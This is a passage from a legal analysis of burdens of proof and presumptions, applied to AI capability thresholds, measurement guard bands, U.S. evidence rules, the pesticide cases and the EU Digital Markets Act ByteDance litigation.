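
Nobody knows with much precision how bad each mistake would be for an AI model, but the cutoff score is less sensitive to these estimates than one might expect. If a wrongful release is 5 times as bad as a wrongful restriction, the safeguards apply from a score of 46. If it is 50 times as bad, they apply from 40. A tenfold difference in the ratio therefore moves the cutoff by only six points on this test. People who disagree about which mistake is worse are further apart, with cutoffs of 44 and 57.

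The formula also treats every wrongful release as equally harmful. Among models that score about 50, those over the threshold mostly exceed it by only a few points. Such a model may do little more harm than one just under the threshold, which the law allows without safeguards. An estimate of C_w based on much more capable models would then be too high for close cases. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow criticises deciding by probability alone because it ignores how the rule changes people's behaviour beforehand.

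### Safety margins in measurement standards

OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's edition of a guide known as JCGM 106, describes three decision rules for measurements close to a limit, such as the maximum permitted mercury in waste water. The rules differ in where they place the measured value at which the decision changes, relative to the limit. The guide calls the gap between the two a guard band.

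Under simple acceptance, also called shared risk, an item passes if its measured value is within the limit, with no added margin. Close to the limit, either a pass or a fail can have up to a 50 percent chance of being wrong, so people who use this rule usually cap the measurement uncertainty as well. In one example from the testing of measuring instruments, twice the standard uncertainty (the typical size of the measurement error, expressed as a standard deviation) may be at most a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed to have. An AI law could likewise decide by the score alone but accept only precise tests. To keep twice the standard uncertainty within 2 percentage points, a test would need about 2,500 tasks.

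Guarded acceptance sets the passing value inside the limit, so an item passes only if it very probably complies. This corresponds to placing the burden on the manufacturer. Guarded rejection sets the failing value beyond the limit, which suits an authority that wants clear evidence before it acts against someone.

OIML illustrates guarded rejection with speeding tickets. The speed limit is 100 km/h, and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent of the measured speed. To be at least 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, police must ticket only those measured above about 107 km/h. A driver measured at 103 km/h gets no ticket, despite being about 93 percent likely to have been speeding.

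A second example is nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not give to food-producing animals but that occurs naturally in some of them. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory treats a sample as suspect from 2.37, when the probability that the true concentration exceeds the limit reaches 95 percent. The lower standard makes sense because a suspect sample leads only to a confirmatory test, whereas a driver who gets a ticket may end up in court.

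Every guard band lowers the risk of one kind of mistake and raises the risk of the other. The guide explains how to calculate both risks, but leaves the balance between them as a business or policy decision.

ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking the dimensions of manufactured parts, does make that choice. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017) is the current edition, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023) reproduces its text. Unless the supplier and the customer agree otherwise, the uncertainty counts against the party trying to prove something. A supplier must prove that a part meets the specification, and a customer who wants to reject the part must prove that it does not. The default standard is 95 percent for both. Hiring an outside laboratory does not shift the burden. The party that carries it benefits from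 measuring more precisely.

In the standard, the uncertainty zone is the range between the two, where neither party can prove its claim. For a typical measurement with normally distributed errors, the zone extends 1.65 standard uncertainties on each side of the limit. Near the middle of the scale, a score on the 100-task test has a standard uncertainty of about 5 points, so the zone would extend about 8 points each way, from 42 to 58. This matches the undecided band in the table for s = 0.95 because ISO 14253-1 also assumes no prior knowledge of the part being measured.

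The standard shows that a reseller can bear the burden of proof both as a customer and as a supplier. If the reseller measures a part it has bought and the result falls in the uncertainty zone, it cannot prove to its own supplier that the part is defective, or to its next customer that the part is sound. The standard suggests that the reseller might pass on the original supplier's proof to the customer instead.

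Earlier editions required more certainty, with a guard band two standard uncertainties wide. OIML equates that width with at most a 2.3 percent risk of accepting a defective part. The 2017 edition allows 5 percent. An annex explains that the old fixed bands could raise production costs unnecessarily, so the committee was also weighing the consequences of mistakes.

BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* explains how to compare a result and its uncertainty with a limit, but expressly gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. A law that sets a capability threshold without allocating the burden of persuasion has the same gap.

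### Why real cases are less exact

The numbers in the table only illustrate legal standards. "Clear and convincing", for example, has no agreed figure. If it were set at 0.80 instead of 0.75, a score of 54 would move from a win for the agency into the undecided band. Prakken and Sartor add that reliable probabilities are usually unavailable for legal evidence, so courts have to reason in words. A test score is unusual evidence because its sampling error can be calculated, but the decider must still combine it with expert opinions and documents for which no such calculation is possible.

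The starting assumption also affects the result. Suppose the decider has information about closely related models that is equivalent to 20 extra tasks with 14 successes. Adding this to a score of 46 out of 100 gives 60 successes in 120 tasks, and the probability that the model is over the threshold rises from 21 percent to exactly 50 percent. A law could tell the decider to ignore such information, as ISO 14253-1 does. OIML lets inspectors use it, because the risk of a wrong decision depends partly on how often a factory makes items close to the limit.

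Some scholars of evidence argue that the decider should consider how much evidence lies behind a probability as well as the probability itself. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this the weight of the evidence. On the assumptions used here, a model that completes three tasks out of three is 94 percent likely to be over the threshold, about the same as one that completes 58 out of 100. Few people would be equally willing to decide a case on each result, partly because the uniform prior has far more influence on a test of three tasks. A decider could also rule that three tasks are too few to satisfy the burden of production, in which case the two results would never be compared.

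The most serious omission is error that doesn't come from the random draw of tasks. OIML assumes that the person measuring has already corrected for every known and significant systematic effect, such as a scale that always reads too high. AI testers often cannot correct for weak elicitation, training on the test tasks, lenient grading or an unrepresentative set of tasks. When the size of an effect is known, the decider can adjust the score for it.

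When the size of these effects is unknown, the undecided band widens. Suppose they add an uncertainty of 5 points, about as much as the sampling error of a 100-task test. If the two are independent, the combined uncertainty is about 7 points, and the band at s = 0.95 grows from 42–58 percent to 39–61 percent. More tasks would reduce only the sampling error. A test of 10,000 tasks has a sampling error of half a point, but with the same 5 points of other uncertainty, its undecided band would run from about 42 to 58 percent, the same as for a 100-task test with sampling error alone. A party with the burden of persuasion would then gain more from evidence about elicitation and grading than from a longer test.

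## What shifts after a prima facie showing

When judges say that "the burden shifts" after a prima facie case, the outcome can depend on which burden they think has moved.

Suppose the agency carries both burdens, the standard is "more likely than not", and the agency files a test run in which the model succeeds on 55 of 100 tasks. The developer either files nothing or files its own run, in which the model succeeds on 45 of 100 new tasks. If the developer files its run and the two runs are equally good evidence, the decider has 100 successes in 200 tasks, which is a tie.

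| What moves to the developer | The developer files nothing | The developer files a score of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tactical burden | The decider will probably find the model over the threshold, but need not | The agency loses the tie |
| The burden of production | The decider must find the model over the threshold | The agency loses the tie |
| The burden of persuasion | The decider must find the model over the threshold | The developer loses the tie |

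After a prima facie showing, shifting the burden of production to the developer affects the outcome only if the developer does not respond, while shifting the burden of persuasion affects it only if the developer responds and the decider is still unsure.

### Evidence that permits a finding and evidence that compels one

Lawyers use "prima facie" both for evidence that permits a finding and for evidence that compels one unless the other side answers it. *Some Phases of Presumptions, Particularly Regarding Negotiable Instruments* separates the two meanings. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from certain kinds of accident without direct evidence of it, but it does not have to, even if the defendant offers no evidence.

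A signed promissory note in the lender's hands has a stronger effect. In *Trustees System Co. v. Lisena* (1929), a New Jersey case, the lender's manager testified to the amount due but admitted that others had also kept the records, including a predecessor convicted of embezzlement. The borrower did not testify. One court thought a jury should decide whether to believe the manager. The state's highest court held that the judge could decide for the lender without the jury, because the law presumed from the note itself that it was unpaid, and the borrower had offered nothing to contradict this.

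An unanswered score of 55 is like the promissory note if the AI law contains a presumption, and like the accident if it doesn't. Lawyers broadly agree on both points, but they disagree about what a presumption does after the other side has answered it.

### Thayer's view and Morgan's view

Thayer treated a presumption as a rule about who must produce evidence next. Once the opponent offers enough evidence for a reasonable decider to find that the presumed fact is false, the presumption disappears. Wigmore took the same view, which lawyers call the "bursting bubble" theory. A Missouri judge also expressed this view in 1906.

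On this view, a presumption exists to save time and to draw out evidence from the side that has it, and both purposes are met once that side produces evidence in response. Lawmakers have already chosen who should lose if doubt remains, and a procedural shortcut is a poor reason to reverse that choice mid-case. The theory is also easy to apply. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, had the trial judge alone decide whether the response was sufficient, so the jury need never hear about the presumption.

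Edmund Morgan, a Harvard law professor, thought Thayer's rule gave presumptions far too little force, because a presumption disappears as soon as the opponent offers sufficient evidence, even if nobody believes that evidence. Morgan argued that a presumption should also move the burden of persuasion, so that the opponent must prove the presumed fact false. Lawmakers create presumptions for reasons of fairness, policy and probability, and they assign the burden of persuasion for the same reasons. If those reasons justify requiring a party to produce evidence, they also justify ruling against it when its evidence leaves the matter in doubt.

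Life insurance shows the appeal of Morgan's argument. In *Dick v. New York Life Insurance Co.* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a North Dakota rule for accidental death policies. The rule presumed that a death from a gunshot wound was an accident and required the insurer to prove suicide. Under Thayer's rule, the insurer would need only some evidence of suicide, and the family would then have to prove an accident that perhaps nobody saw.

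Under Thayer's rule, the developer's answer removes the presumption but not the evidence that raised it, so the agency's score of 55 still counts. The choice between Thayer's rule and Morgan's therefore matters most when the fact that triggers the presumption is weak evidence. Suppose a law presumes that an untested model is over the threshold, and the developer files a mediocre test that is just good enough for the decider to consider. Under Thayer's rule, the presumption disappears and the agency has almost no evidence left, because the earlier lack of a test shows very little about what the model can do. Under Morgan's rule, the developer would have to use that mediocre test to convince the decider that the model is under the threshold.

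### Federal Rule of Evidence 301

Congress had to choose between the two theories in the 1970s, when it enacted rules of evidence for the federal courts. The committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* record the dispute over Rule 301, which governs presumptions in civil cases. The draft the Supreme Court sent to Congress followed Morgan. The House of Representatives thought Morgan's rule gave presumptions too much force and Thayer's too little. It proposed leaving the burden of persuasion where it was but letting the jury weigh the presumption as evidence even after it had been contradicted.

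The Senate committee objected that a presumption is a way of dealing with evidence, not evidence itself. California had tried a similar rule and repealed it in 1965, after what the committee called "93 troublesome years". In the two-run example, the decider would have to add a presumption to 100 successes in 200 tasks, and nobody could say how many successes the presumption was worth.

Congress adopted the Senate's version in 1975. Under Rule 301, a presumption requires the opposing party to produce rebuttal evidence, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party that had it originally. *Federal Rule 301*, a chapter of an evidence textbook, reports that courts and commentators regard this as essentially Thayer's view. The rule does not specify how much evidence is enough to rebut a presumption. Courts apply the sufficiency test to the opposing party's evidence, asking whether a reasonable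 jury could find from it that the presumed fact is false.

A presumption can still affect jury instructions after the opponent offers contrary evidence. According to the U.S. Code notes, if the opponent offers no such evidence, the judge tells jurors that they may presume the fact once they find the facts behind it. If the opponent does offer contrary evidence, the judge can no longer say this but may still tell jurors that they may infer the fact.

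States differ on whether a presumption can shift the burden of persuasion. Minnesota's rule, in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings*, follows Thayer and adds that the "risk of nonpersuasion" stays with the same party throughout the trial. Florida uses both theories, and *The Evidence Code*, a trial lawyer's guide, explains that some Florida presumptions affect only the burden of producing evidence, while others can shift the burden of persuasion. A presumption shifts only the burden of production if it mainly helps the court decide the particular case, but it shifts the burden of persuasion if it carries out a public policy.

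Florida's distinction would suit an AI law. A presumption that the released version of a model has the same abilities as the last version tested is mostly a convenience, so Thayer's rule would be enough. If lawmakers instead want safeguards on models whose status is in doubt, their presumption serves a public policy and needs the effect Morgan proposed.

Rule 301 allows Congress to provide otherwise by statute, so Congress could write a presumption that shifts either burden. The Constitution once seemed to restrict that choice. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that presumed a railroad negligent when its trains injured someone, partly because the railroad only had to produce some evidence in reply. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia law that made the railroad prove it had taken care. The committee that drafted Rule 301 doubted the Court would still decide the Georgia case the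 same way. It thought *Dick* had removed any doubt that presumptions could constitutionally shift the burden of persuasion in civil cases.

The Federal Rules of Evidence generally do not bind agencies in their own hearings, so an AI law that relied on a presumption in those hearings would have to specify the presumption's effect.

### Two runs and an exact tie

The two theories give opposite answers when the agency files a score of 55 and the developer files a score of 45. On the assumptions used for the earlier calculations, the model is 84 percent likely to be over the threshold given the agency's score alone, and 16 percent likely given the developer's score alone. Chance can produce a gap this large even when both sides test properly. If the model's true ability were exactly 50 percent, two honest runs of 100 tasks would differ by at least ten points about 18 percent of the time.

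Suppose the law presumes that a model is over the threshold after any score above 50. Under Thayer's rule, a score of 45 on a second run is easily enough to rebut the presumption. The decider then weighs both runs and finds a probability of exactly 0.5 that the model is over the threshold. The agency needed to show more than 0.5, so it loses and the safeguards do not apply.

Under Morgan's rule, the agency's score shifts the burden of persuasion to the developer, who must show that the model is probably not over the threshold. The probability of that is also exactly 0.5, so the developer loses and the safeguards apply.

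If one run is better evidence than the other, there may be no tie to break. The table shows what happens when either side doubles the length of its run and gets the same percentage score. It assumes that the standard is the same whether the developer or the agency has the burden. "Yes" means that the safeguards apply.

| Agency's run | Developer's run | Probability that the model is over | Thayer, s = 0.5 | Morgan, s = 0.5 | Thayer, s = 0.75 | Morgan, s = 0.75 |
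|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 50% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 110 of 200 | 45 of 100 | 72% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 55 of 100 | 90 of 200 | 28% | No | No | No | Yes |

At a standard of 0.5, the side with the longer run wins under both theories. At 0.75, doubling a run doesn't change the outcome, because neither side can yet meet the standard. If the agency ran 300 tasks and the model completed 165, the probability would rise to 0.84 and the agency would win under both theories.

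A run can also be better evidence because of how the testers carried it out. Suppose the agency shows that the developer gave the model too little computing time, and the decider concludes that this lowered the score by four points. Correcting the developer's score from 45 to 49 raises the probability to 71 percent. If the decider rejects the developer's run altogether, the probability returns to 84 percent. Pooling the runs as equals may favour the developer anyway, since weak elicitation can produce a low score.

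### When an employer must explain itself

The U.S. Supreme Court has applied both approaches in employment cases. *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) concerned Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work. Joyce Burdine claimed that a state agency had refused to promote her, and later dismissed her, because she was a woman. A worker can make a prima facie case of discrimination by showing, for example, that she was qualified for an open position and that the employer rejected her and kept looking for someone else. Proving these facts raises a presumption of discrimination because it rules out the most common innocent explanations.

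The appeals court had required the employer to prove that it had legitimate reasons and that the people it chose were better qualified. The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that judgment and sent the case back. An employer must produce admissible evidence of a clear and specific reason, but does not have to persuade the court that this was its real reason. The worker carries the burden of persuasion throughout. The Court thought this was fair because a specific reason gives the worker something to attack, and because she can obtain the employer's files before trial. The employer still has a practical incentive to be convincing, and this incentive is the tactical burden.

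*St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) took the same rule further. Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a Missouri halfway house, was fired for what his employer described as repeated and serious rule violations. The trial judge did not believe this explanation. He still ruled against Hicks, who had shown that his superiors wanted to get rid of him but not that their motive was racial rather than personal.

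The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the judge could rule for the employer despite disbelieving its reasons. The employer had met its burden of production by offering reasons, even false ones, and the presumption of discrimination had then disappeared. A judge or jury that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but does not have to. Justice Souter argued in dissent that an employer who lies would be better off than one who says nothing, because the silent employer loses automatically. He also feared that workers would have to disprove reasons the employer had never given. The majority replied that Title VII punishes discrimination, and that a false explanation does not always hide it.

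In the AI example, *Hicks* would matter most under a demanding standard. Suppose the agency must prove its case to 95 percent and files a score of 55, and the decider finds the run the developer files in response worthless. The probability that the agency is right remains 84 percent, so the agency loses. A developer that had filed nothing would have lost to the presumption, so under Thayer's rule even a poor answer can help the developer if it passes the sufficiency test.

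In *NLRB v. Transportation Management Corp.* (1983), by contrast, the employer bore a burden of persuasion. It had dismissed Sam Santillo, a bus driver, soon after he began to organise a union, and said that he had left his keys in the bus and taken unauthorised breaks. Under the National Labor Relations Board's rule, the General Counsel first had to prove that hostility to the union had contributed to the dismissal. The employer could then win only by proving that it would have dismissed him anyway.

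The Supreme Court upheld this rule unanimously. By that stage, the General Counsel had persuaded the Board that the employer had acted partly from an illegal motive. The Court considered it fair for the employer to bear the risk that nobody could separate the legal motive from the illegal one, because the employer's wrongdoing had created that risk.

The two sets of cases are easier to reconcile than the word "shift" implies, because they involve different numbers of issues. In *Burdine* and *Hicks*, the parties disputed a single issue, whether the employer had discriminated, and the worker kept the burden of persuasion. The Board's rule involved two issues. The General Counsel had to prove the illegal motive, and the employer had to prove that it would have taken the same action without that motive.

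An AI law could apply the reasoning about wrongdoing more narrowly. Suppose a developer deletes the logs of its run, and the decider can no longer tell whether the model failed the tasks or refused to attempt them. The developer caused that doubt, so the law could fairly make the developer prove that the failures were genuine. The agency would still have to prove that the model was over the threshold.

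### How pesticide cancellation splits the burdens

American pesticide law can make the side defending a registration lose when the evidence is evenly balanced, without using a presumption. EPA or an opponent of a pesticide may seek to cancel its registration. The cancellation hearing can address the pesticide's safety, unlike a hearing on a suspension for missing a data call-in deadline.

Section 164.80 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure. Under eCFR's *The Hearings*, the government's online text as of 10 August 2026, the side that wants cancellation has the "burden of going forward to present an affirmative case", which is a burden of production. The proponent of the registration, usually the manufacturer, has the "ultimate burden of persuasion" on all issues. If EPA refuses to register a new product, the applicant must also present its case first, so it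 carries both burdens.

In a cancellation hearing, the manufacturer carries the burden of persuasion from the start, so that burden does not shift. In the two-run example, this rule gives the same result as Morgan's. The agency's 55 would be its affirmative case, and the developer would lose the tie.

The two rules give different results if the agency's own evidence weakens. Suppose the developer files no run of its own but shows that the agency's grader wrongly counted five failures as successes. The corrected score is 50, and the probability that the model is over the threshold is 0.5. Under Morgan's rule, the agency loses because it has not proved a score above 50, so the presumption never arises. Under the pesticide rule, the developer loses because the agency has presented its case and the developer still bears the burden of persuasion.

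The burdens change again after a final order against a pesticide. Under section 164.132, as reproduced in the eCFR, anyone who asks EPA to reverse or modify the order must proceed first and carries the burden of proof. The applicant must show that substantial new evidence exists and that it requires the change.

### Why the manufacturer must persuade

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained this allocation in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976). EPA had suspended the registrations of two pesticides, heptachlor and chlordane, under a power to stop a product's use before a cancellation case is finished. Velsicol Chemical Corporation objected that the Administrative Procedure Act put the burden of persuasion on whoever wanted the suspension. The court rejected that argument and answered it at greater length in a supplemental opinion, which appears in the Environmental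 Law Reporter as *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977).

One of its two grounds was that "burden of proof" in the Act meant only the burden of production. The Supreme Court endorsed that reading in a footnote to *Transportation Management*, but rejected the footnote eleven years later in *Greenwich Collieries*. The Board's rule for employers remained valid because the General Counsel still had to prove the illegal motive first.

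The D.C. Circuit's other ground is independent of that reading. The Act lets other statutes allocate the burden differently, and the court found that Congress had done so for pesticides in 1964. Before then, a manufacturer could insist on registration "under protest" even if the government believed its product was dangerous. The product stayed on the market, and the government had to prove a violation. Congress abolished this procedure to protect the public while the evidence was incomplete. Congresswoman Sullivan, who supported the change, warned that great damage could occur while the government was developing the data it needed.

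The court added that the manufacturer has, or should have, the safety information. It also saw no reason to treat suspension differently from cancellation, since the public faces the same risks while either case continues. In the court's view, Congress had decided that the public should not bear the risk of uncertainty about a poison.

A challenger still has to produce some evidence, but much less than proof of harm. The court repeated its earlier view that a "substantial question of safety" is enough to trigger cancellation proceedings. In 1969, a House committee had complained that officials were failing to act because they wrongly believed they needed positive evidence of a hazard, when a lack of adequate assurance of safety was enough.

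The D.C. Circuit found the allocation mainly in committee reports and earlier decisions, so a manufacturer could bring a new challenge under *Greenwich Collieries*, arguing that Congress must put the allocation in the text of the statute. The supplemental opinion contains a reasonable answer, which is that courts had already read the 1964 law this way when Congress amended it in 1972, and Congress did not change the allocation.

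### Chlorpyrifos and the missing safety finding

A dispute over chlorpyrifos, an insecticide registered since 1965, raised the same question under a different statute. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bans pesticide residue on food unless EPA has set a tolerance, the maximum amount allowed. EPA may establish a tolerance or "leave in effect" an existing one only if it determines that the tolerance is safe. A tolerance is safe if there is a reasonable certainty that all exposures combined, including those from drinking water, will cause no harm.

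In 2007, two environmental groups petitioned EPA to revoke every chlorpyrifos tolerance. They cited experiments on rats and mice, and a Columbia University study that linked exposure before birth to developmental problems in children. In 2016, EPA itself found the tolerances unsafe, estimating that children aged one and two were exposed through food to 140 times its level of concern. About five months later, in April 2017, EPA denied the petition, saying the science was "unresolved". In 2019 it added that the groups had not supplied valid, complete and reliable evidence.

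In *League of United Latin Am. Citizens v. Regan* (2021), a divided Ninth Circuit held that petitioners carry only a burden of production. EPA's regulation requires them to provide "reasonable grounds", including an assertion of facts supported by data if available. EPA may reject a frivolous petition at the start, but it published this one in October 2007, which by law it could do only after finding that the petition met the requirements. The majority would not let EPA claim more than a dozen years later that the petition had not met them.

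The Ninth Circuit majority held that the burden of persuasion always rests on the party that claims a tolerance is safe. It relied mainly on the statute, but also on EPA's rules for evidentiary hearings, which assign the burden to that party. Because EPA had held no such hearing, the majority treated those rules only as an illustration.

Judge Bybee, in dissent, accused the majority of misallocating the risk of nonpersuasion. As the majority describes his position, EPA can find a tolerance safe, find it unsafe, or be unable or unwilling to decide. In the last situation, he thought, the statute let EPA keep the tolerance based on its 2006 safety finding. The majority answered that Congress had "excluded the middle". Denying the petition left the tolerances in effect, which EPA could lawfully do only if it found them safe.

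Both sides could accept that the science was uncertain and still disagree about whether that uncertainty should preserve the tolerances or end them. EPA was not a neutral decider either, because it was judging the question while defending its earlier answer. In the majority's view, an agency that could not persuade itself of safety had to act as if a manufacturer had failed to persuade it.

The allocation also made it less useful to attack the petitioners' evidence. A party that has to prove safety gains little by finding a flaw in evidence of harm, because the flaw is not in itself evidence of safety. EPA complained that it lacked the raw data from the Columbia study, which the university had withheld partly to protect the families' privacy. The Ninth Circuit said that the missing data might reduce the study's value but would not change the result.

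The court ordered EPA either to modify the tolerances and publish a finding that they were safe, or to revoke them all. EPA revoked them all in *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocations* (2021), explaining that it could not conclude that exposure met the safety standard. It did not need to prove that the residues were causing harm.

In November 2023 another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, set the revocation aside. In a 2020 document, EPA had identified eleven crops on which farmers might safely continue to use chlorpyrifos, and the court held that EPA should have considered keeping those uses. Chervenak (2025), in *Incorrect & Pernicious*, criticises the ruling, arguing that the document was only a proposal and that the judges substituted their own policy for EPA's. In December 2024, EPA proposed to keep only the eleven uses, including apples, soybeans and wheat, and only in certain states.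 It estimated that this could reduce the amount applied by 70 percent from historical levels. In February 2025, EPA announced that it would reopen the public comment period, and it planned an interim decision on the pesticide's registration for 2026.

The Eighth Circuit case was about how much to ban, which can matter as much as who carries the burden. The statute counts total exposure, so a smaller group of uses might meet the safety standard even though EPA could not find all the uses safe together. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a model that exceeds the threshold only when it has certain software tools. The developer might be able to prove that a version without those tools is under the threshold, even if it could not prove this for the full product.

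## Numerical thresholds as presumptions in EU platform law

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU regulation of 2022, places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose online platforms many businesses depend on to reach customers. Whether a company is a gatekeeper is partly a matter of judgement, but the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, presumes that a company is one if it reaches certain numerical thresholds. The company may try to rebut this presumption. The EU later used similar wording in its AI Act.

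The figures stand in for three requirements in Article 3(1). A gatekeeper must meet all three.

| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least EUR 7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least EUR 75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
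| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | The same user figures in each of the last three financial years |

Lawmakers chose this method partly for speed. In *ByteDance v Commission*, the General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two main courts, recounts their complaint that authorities can enforce ordinary competition law only after the event and must first investigate very complex facts case by case.

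A company that meets the numerical thresholds must notify the Commission, and may send its rebuttal with the notification. The Commission then has 45 working days to decide. Under Article 3(5), it may reject the rebuttal at once if the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If they do, it may open a market investigation, a longer inquiry into whether the company meets the three requirements.

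A company can therefore dispute the figures, or accept them and argue that they give a false picture of its position. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accepted the figures, while the online retailer Zalando disputed the figures in its case, which arose under a related law.

### TikTok's case against the presumptions

ByteDance notified the Commission in July 2023, and the Commission designated it as a gatekeeper two months later. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance's EU turnover was below EUR 7.5 billion, but its worldwide market value was above EUR 75 billion, and meeting either financial threshold is enough. This was a clear case on the numbers, unlike a score of 51 on the 100-task test.

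ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from its business in China and showed little about its impact in Europe. The General Court held that the Commission had made a legal error in dismissing the company's low EU turnover as irrelevant, because low turnover could help show that a company had little prospect of making money from its European users. *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance’s gatekeeper designation*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that the error did not change the outcome. ByteDance could use wealth from China to strengthen its position in Europe. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a commentary on the later appeal, the court left it to ByteDance to prove that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, which it had not done.

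ByteDance also pointed out that most people on TikTok use rival networks too, which is known as multi-homing. If businesses can reach the same people through Instagram, TikTok may not be an important gateway. At the appeal hearing, ByteDance's lawyer put the share of such users at 70 to 80 percent, according to CNA's *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*. The General Court had answered that multi-homing is common on social networks. Many of TikTok's users were already on Facebook and Instagram when it arrived, so one would expect them to use TikTok alongside them.

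The multi-homing figure may well be accurate and still be weak evidence against the presumption. A fact counts against a presumption only if it is less likely when the presumption is correct than when it is wrong. If three-quarters of TikTok's users would multi-home whether or not TikTok was an important gateway, the figure does not change the probability that it is one.

ByteDance's other main argument was that it was still a challenger. Meta and Alphabet had imitated TikTok's short videos with Reels and Shorts, and both services grew rapidly. Kroet (2024), in *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act*, reports that the court accepted that ByteDance was a challenger in 2018 but found that TikTok had quickly consolidated its position and then strengthened it.

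### What counts as rebuttal evidence

The parties also disagreed about what kind of evidence a company may use. Recital 23 in the DMA's preamble limits the Commission to evidence directly related to the figures. It rules out arguments about how to define the market or the efficiency of the company's conduct. ByteDance feared that the Commission would discard any evidence not expressed in numbers.

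The General Court held that the Commission must consider any argument that relates directly to one of the presumptions, whether or not it includes figures. Otherwise a company could never rebut the presumption of an entrenched position, because the only relevant item in recital 23 is the number of years for which the company has met the user thresholds, and the presumption already rests on that number.

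For results near a threshold, the most useful factor in the recital is how far the user numbers exceed it. A company with 46 million users could cite its closeness to the threshold as part of its rebuttal. TikTok could not make that argument, and the Commission instead relied on how far TikTok was above the threshold.

### How strong the rebuttal must be

Under Recital 23, the company bears "the burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption, which sounds like a burden of production. ByteDance argued for a similar burden, saying that prima facie evidence, or doubts about whether it met the requirements, should be enough to open a market investigation. It also complained that the Commission had asked for "convincing" evidence.

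The General Court disagreed about the investigation. It considered that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5) show that the standard of proof is high. The company's arguments must be capable of showing "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question, so mere doubts are not enough.

The court also said that requiring evidence that rebutted the presumption "once and for all" would have gone beyond Article 3(5). It found no sign that the Commission had meant this by "convincing", a word the Commission had used only once in setting out the standard.

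The resulting duty is best understood as a burden of persuasion on the preliminary issue of whether the case against the presumption is strong enough to investigate. Its consequences resemble those of a burden of production, because a company that meets it may get only an investigation, and otherwise loses without one. But the Commission weighs the evidence itself and applies a high standard instead of the lenient sufficiency test.

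It is less clear whether the company must make it highly plausible that the presumption is open to question, or that the company is not a gatekeeper. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the company is not a gatekeeper. The presumption is then plainly open to question, which is enough on a literal reading of the court's words. But if the company's claim must itself be highly plausible, the company has failed, because the claim is still more likely false than true. The court's treatment of ByteDance's "doubts" suggests that it wanted something closer to the stricter reading, though it did not specify a probability.

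### Who loses if the investigation is inconclusive

Wolters Kluwer reports that, at the appeal hearing, the Commission said the company bears the burden of proof from the notification through to the market investigation. If that is right, a company that persuades the Commission to investigate still loses if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end of the investigation. The presumption then shifts the burden of persuasion to the company, as Morgan wanted, but the company must also pass a demanding preliminary test.

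A law modelled on the DMA would apply that test to the two-run example, in which the agency's 55 and the developer's 45 end in a tie. The burden would stay on the developer throughout, so without further evidence the safeguards would apply.

On ByteDance's reading, however, the agency would have to investigate because of the developer's run, and might test the model on another 1,000 tasks. If the model's true ability is 45 percent, that test would very probably show it. On the stricter reading, the agency could refuse to investigate, since a second run that only balances the first does not make the developer's claim highly plausible. The preliminary standard therefore determines whether anyone gathers the evidence that could resolve the conflict between the two runs.

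### One opportunity to produce evidence

The General Court held that a company cannot challenge the presumptions in court with arguments or evidence it did not first present to the Commission. ByteDance argued on appeal that TikTok had only 8 to 12 percent of the market, but according to Wolters Kluwer, that argument relied on evidence the General Court had found inadmissible.

This deadline is easier to defend if the company knows what it has to answer. The Commission sent ByteDance its preliminary views on 26 July 2023, and ByteDance replied a week later. ByteDance complained that the final decision relied on new facts, some of them from online articles and blogs. It had argued, for example, that TikTok was not part of an ecosystem, a group of connected services that keeps users with one company. The Commission decided that ByteDance did have an ecosystem, without first telling the company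 it held this view. The General Court acknowledged the omission but let the decision stand because the Commission's other reasons were enough.

The Wolters Kluwer commentary finds some merit in ByteDance's objection to the procedure. A company that has one exchange with the Commission cannot easily predict how much evidence it will need, so the commentary considers it reasonable to require less evidence at the notification stage and more in the investigation. But the Commission has only 45 working days, which leaves little time for a second exchange. An AI law with similarly short deadlines could reduce the problem by listing in advance the tests and records that a rebuttal must contain.

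### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and 15 judges heard the case on 12 May 2026. The company argued that it needed only to "call into question" its gatekeeper status rather than disprove it outright (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*).

ByteDance's main legal argument was that Article 3(5) contains two tests. On its reading, a company must demonstrate that, exceptionally, it does not meet the requirements if it wants to escape designation, but to obtain an investigation it only has to call the presumptions manifestly into question, with arguments that are supported by evidence but need not be proven yet. ByteDance said that the General Court had merged the two tests. The Commission replied that there is only one.

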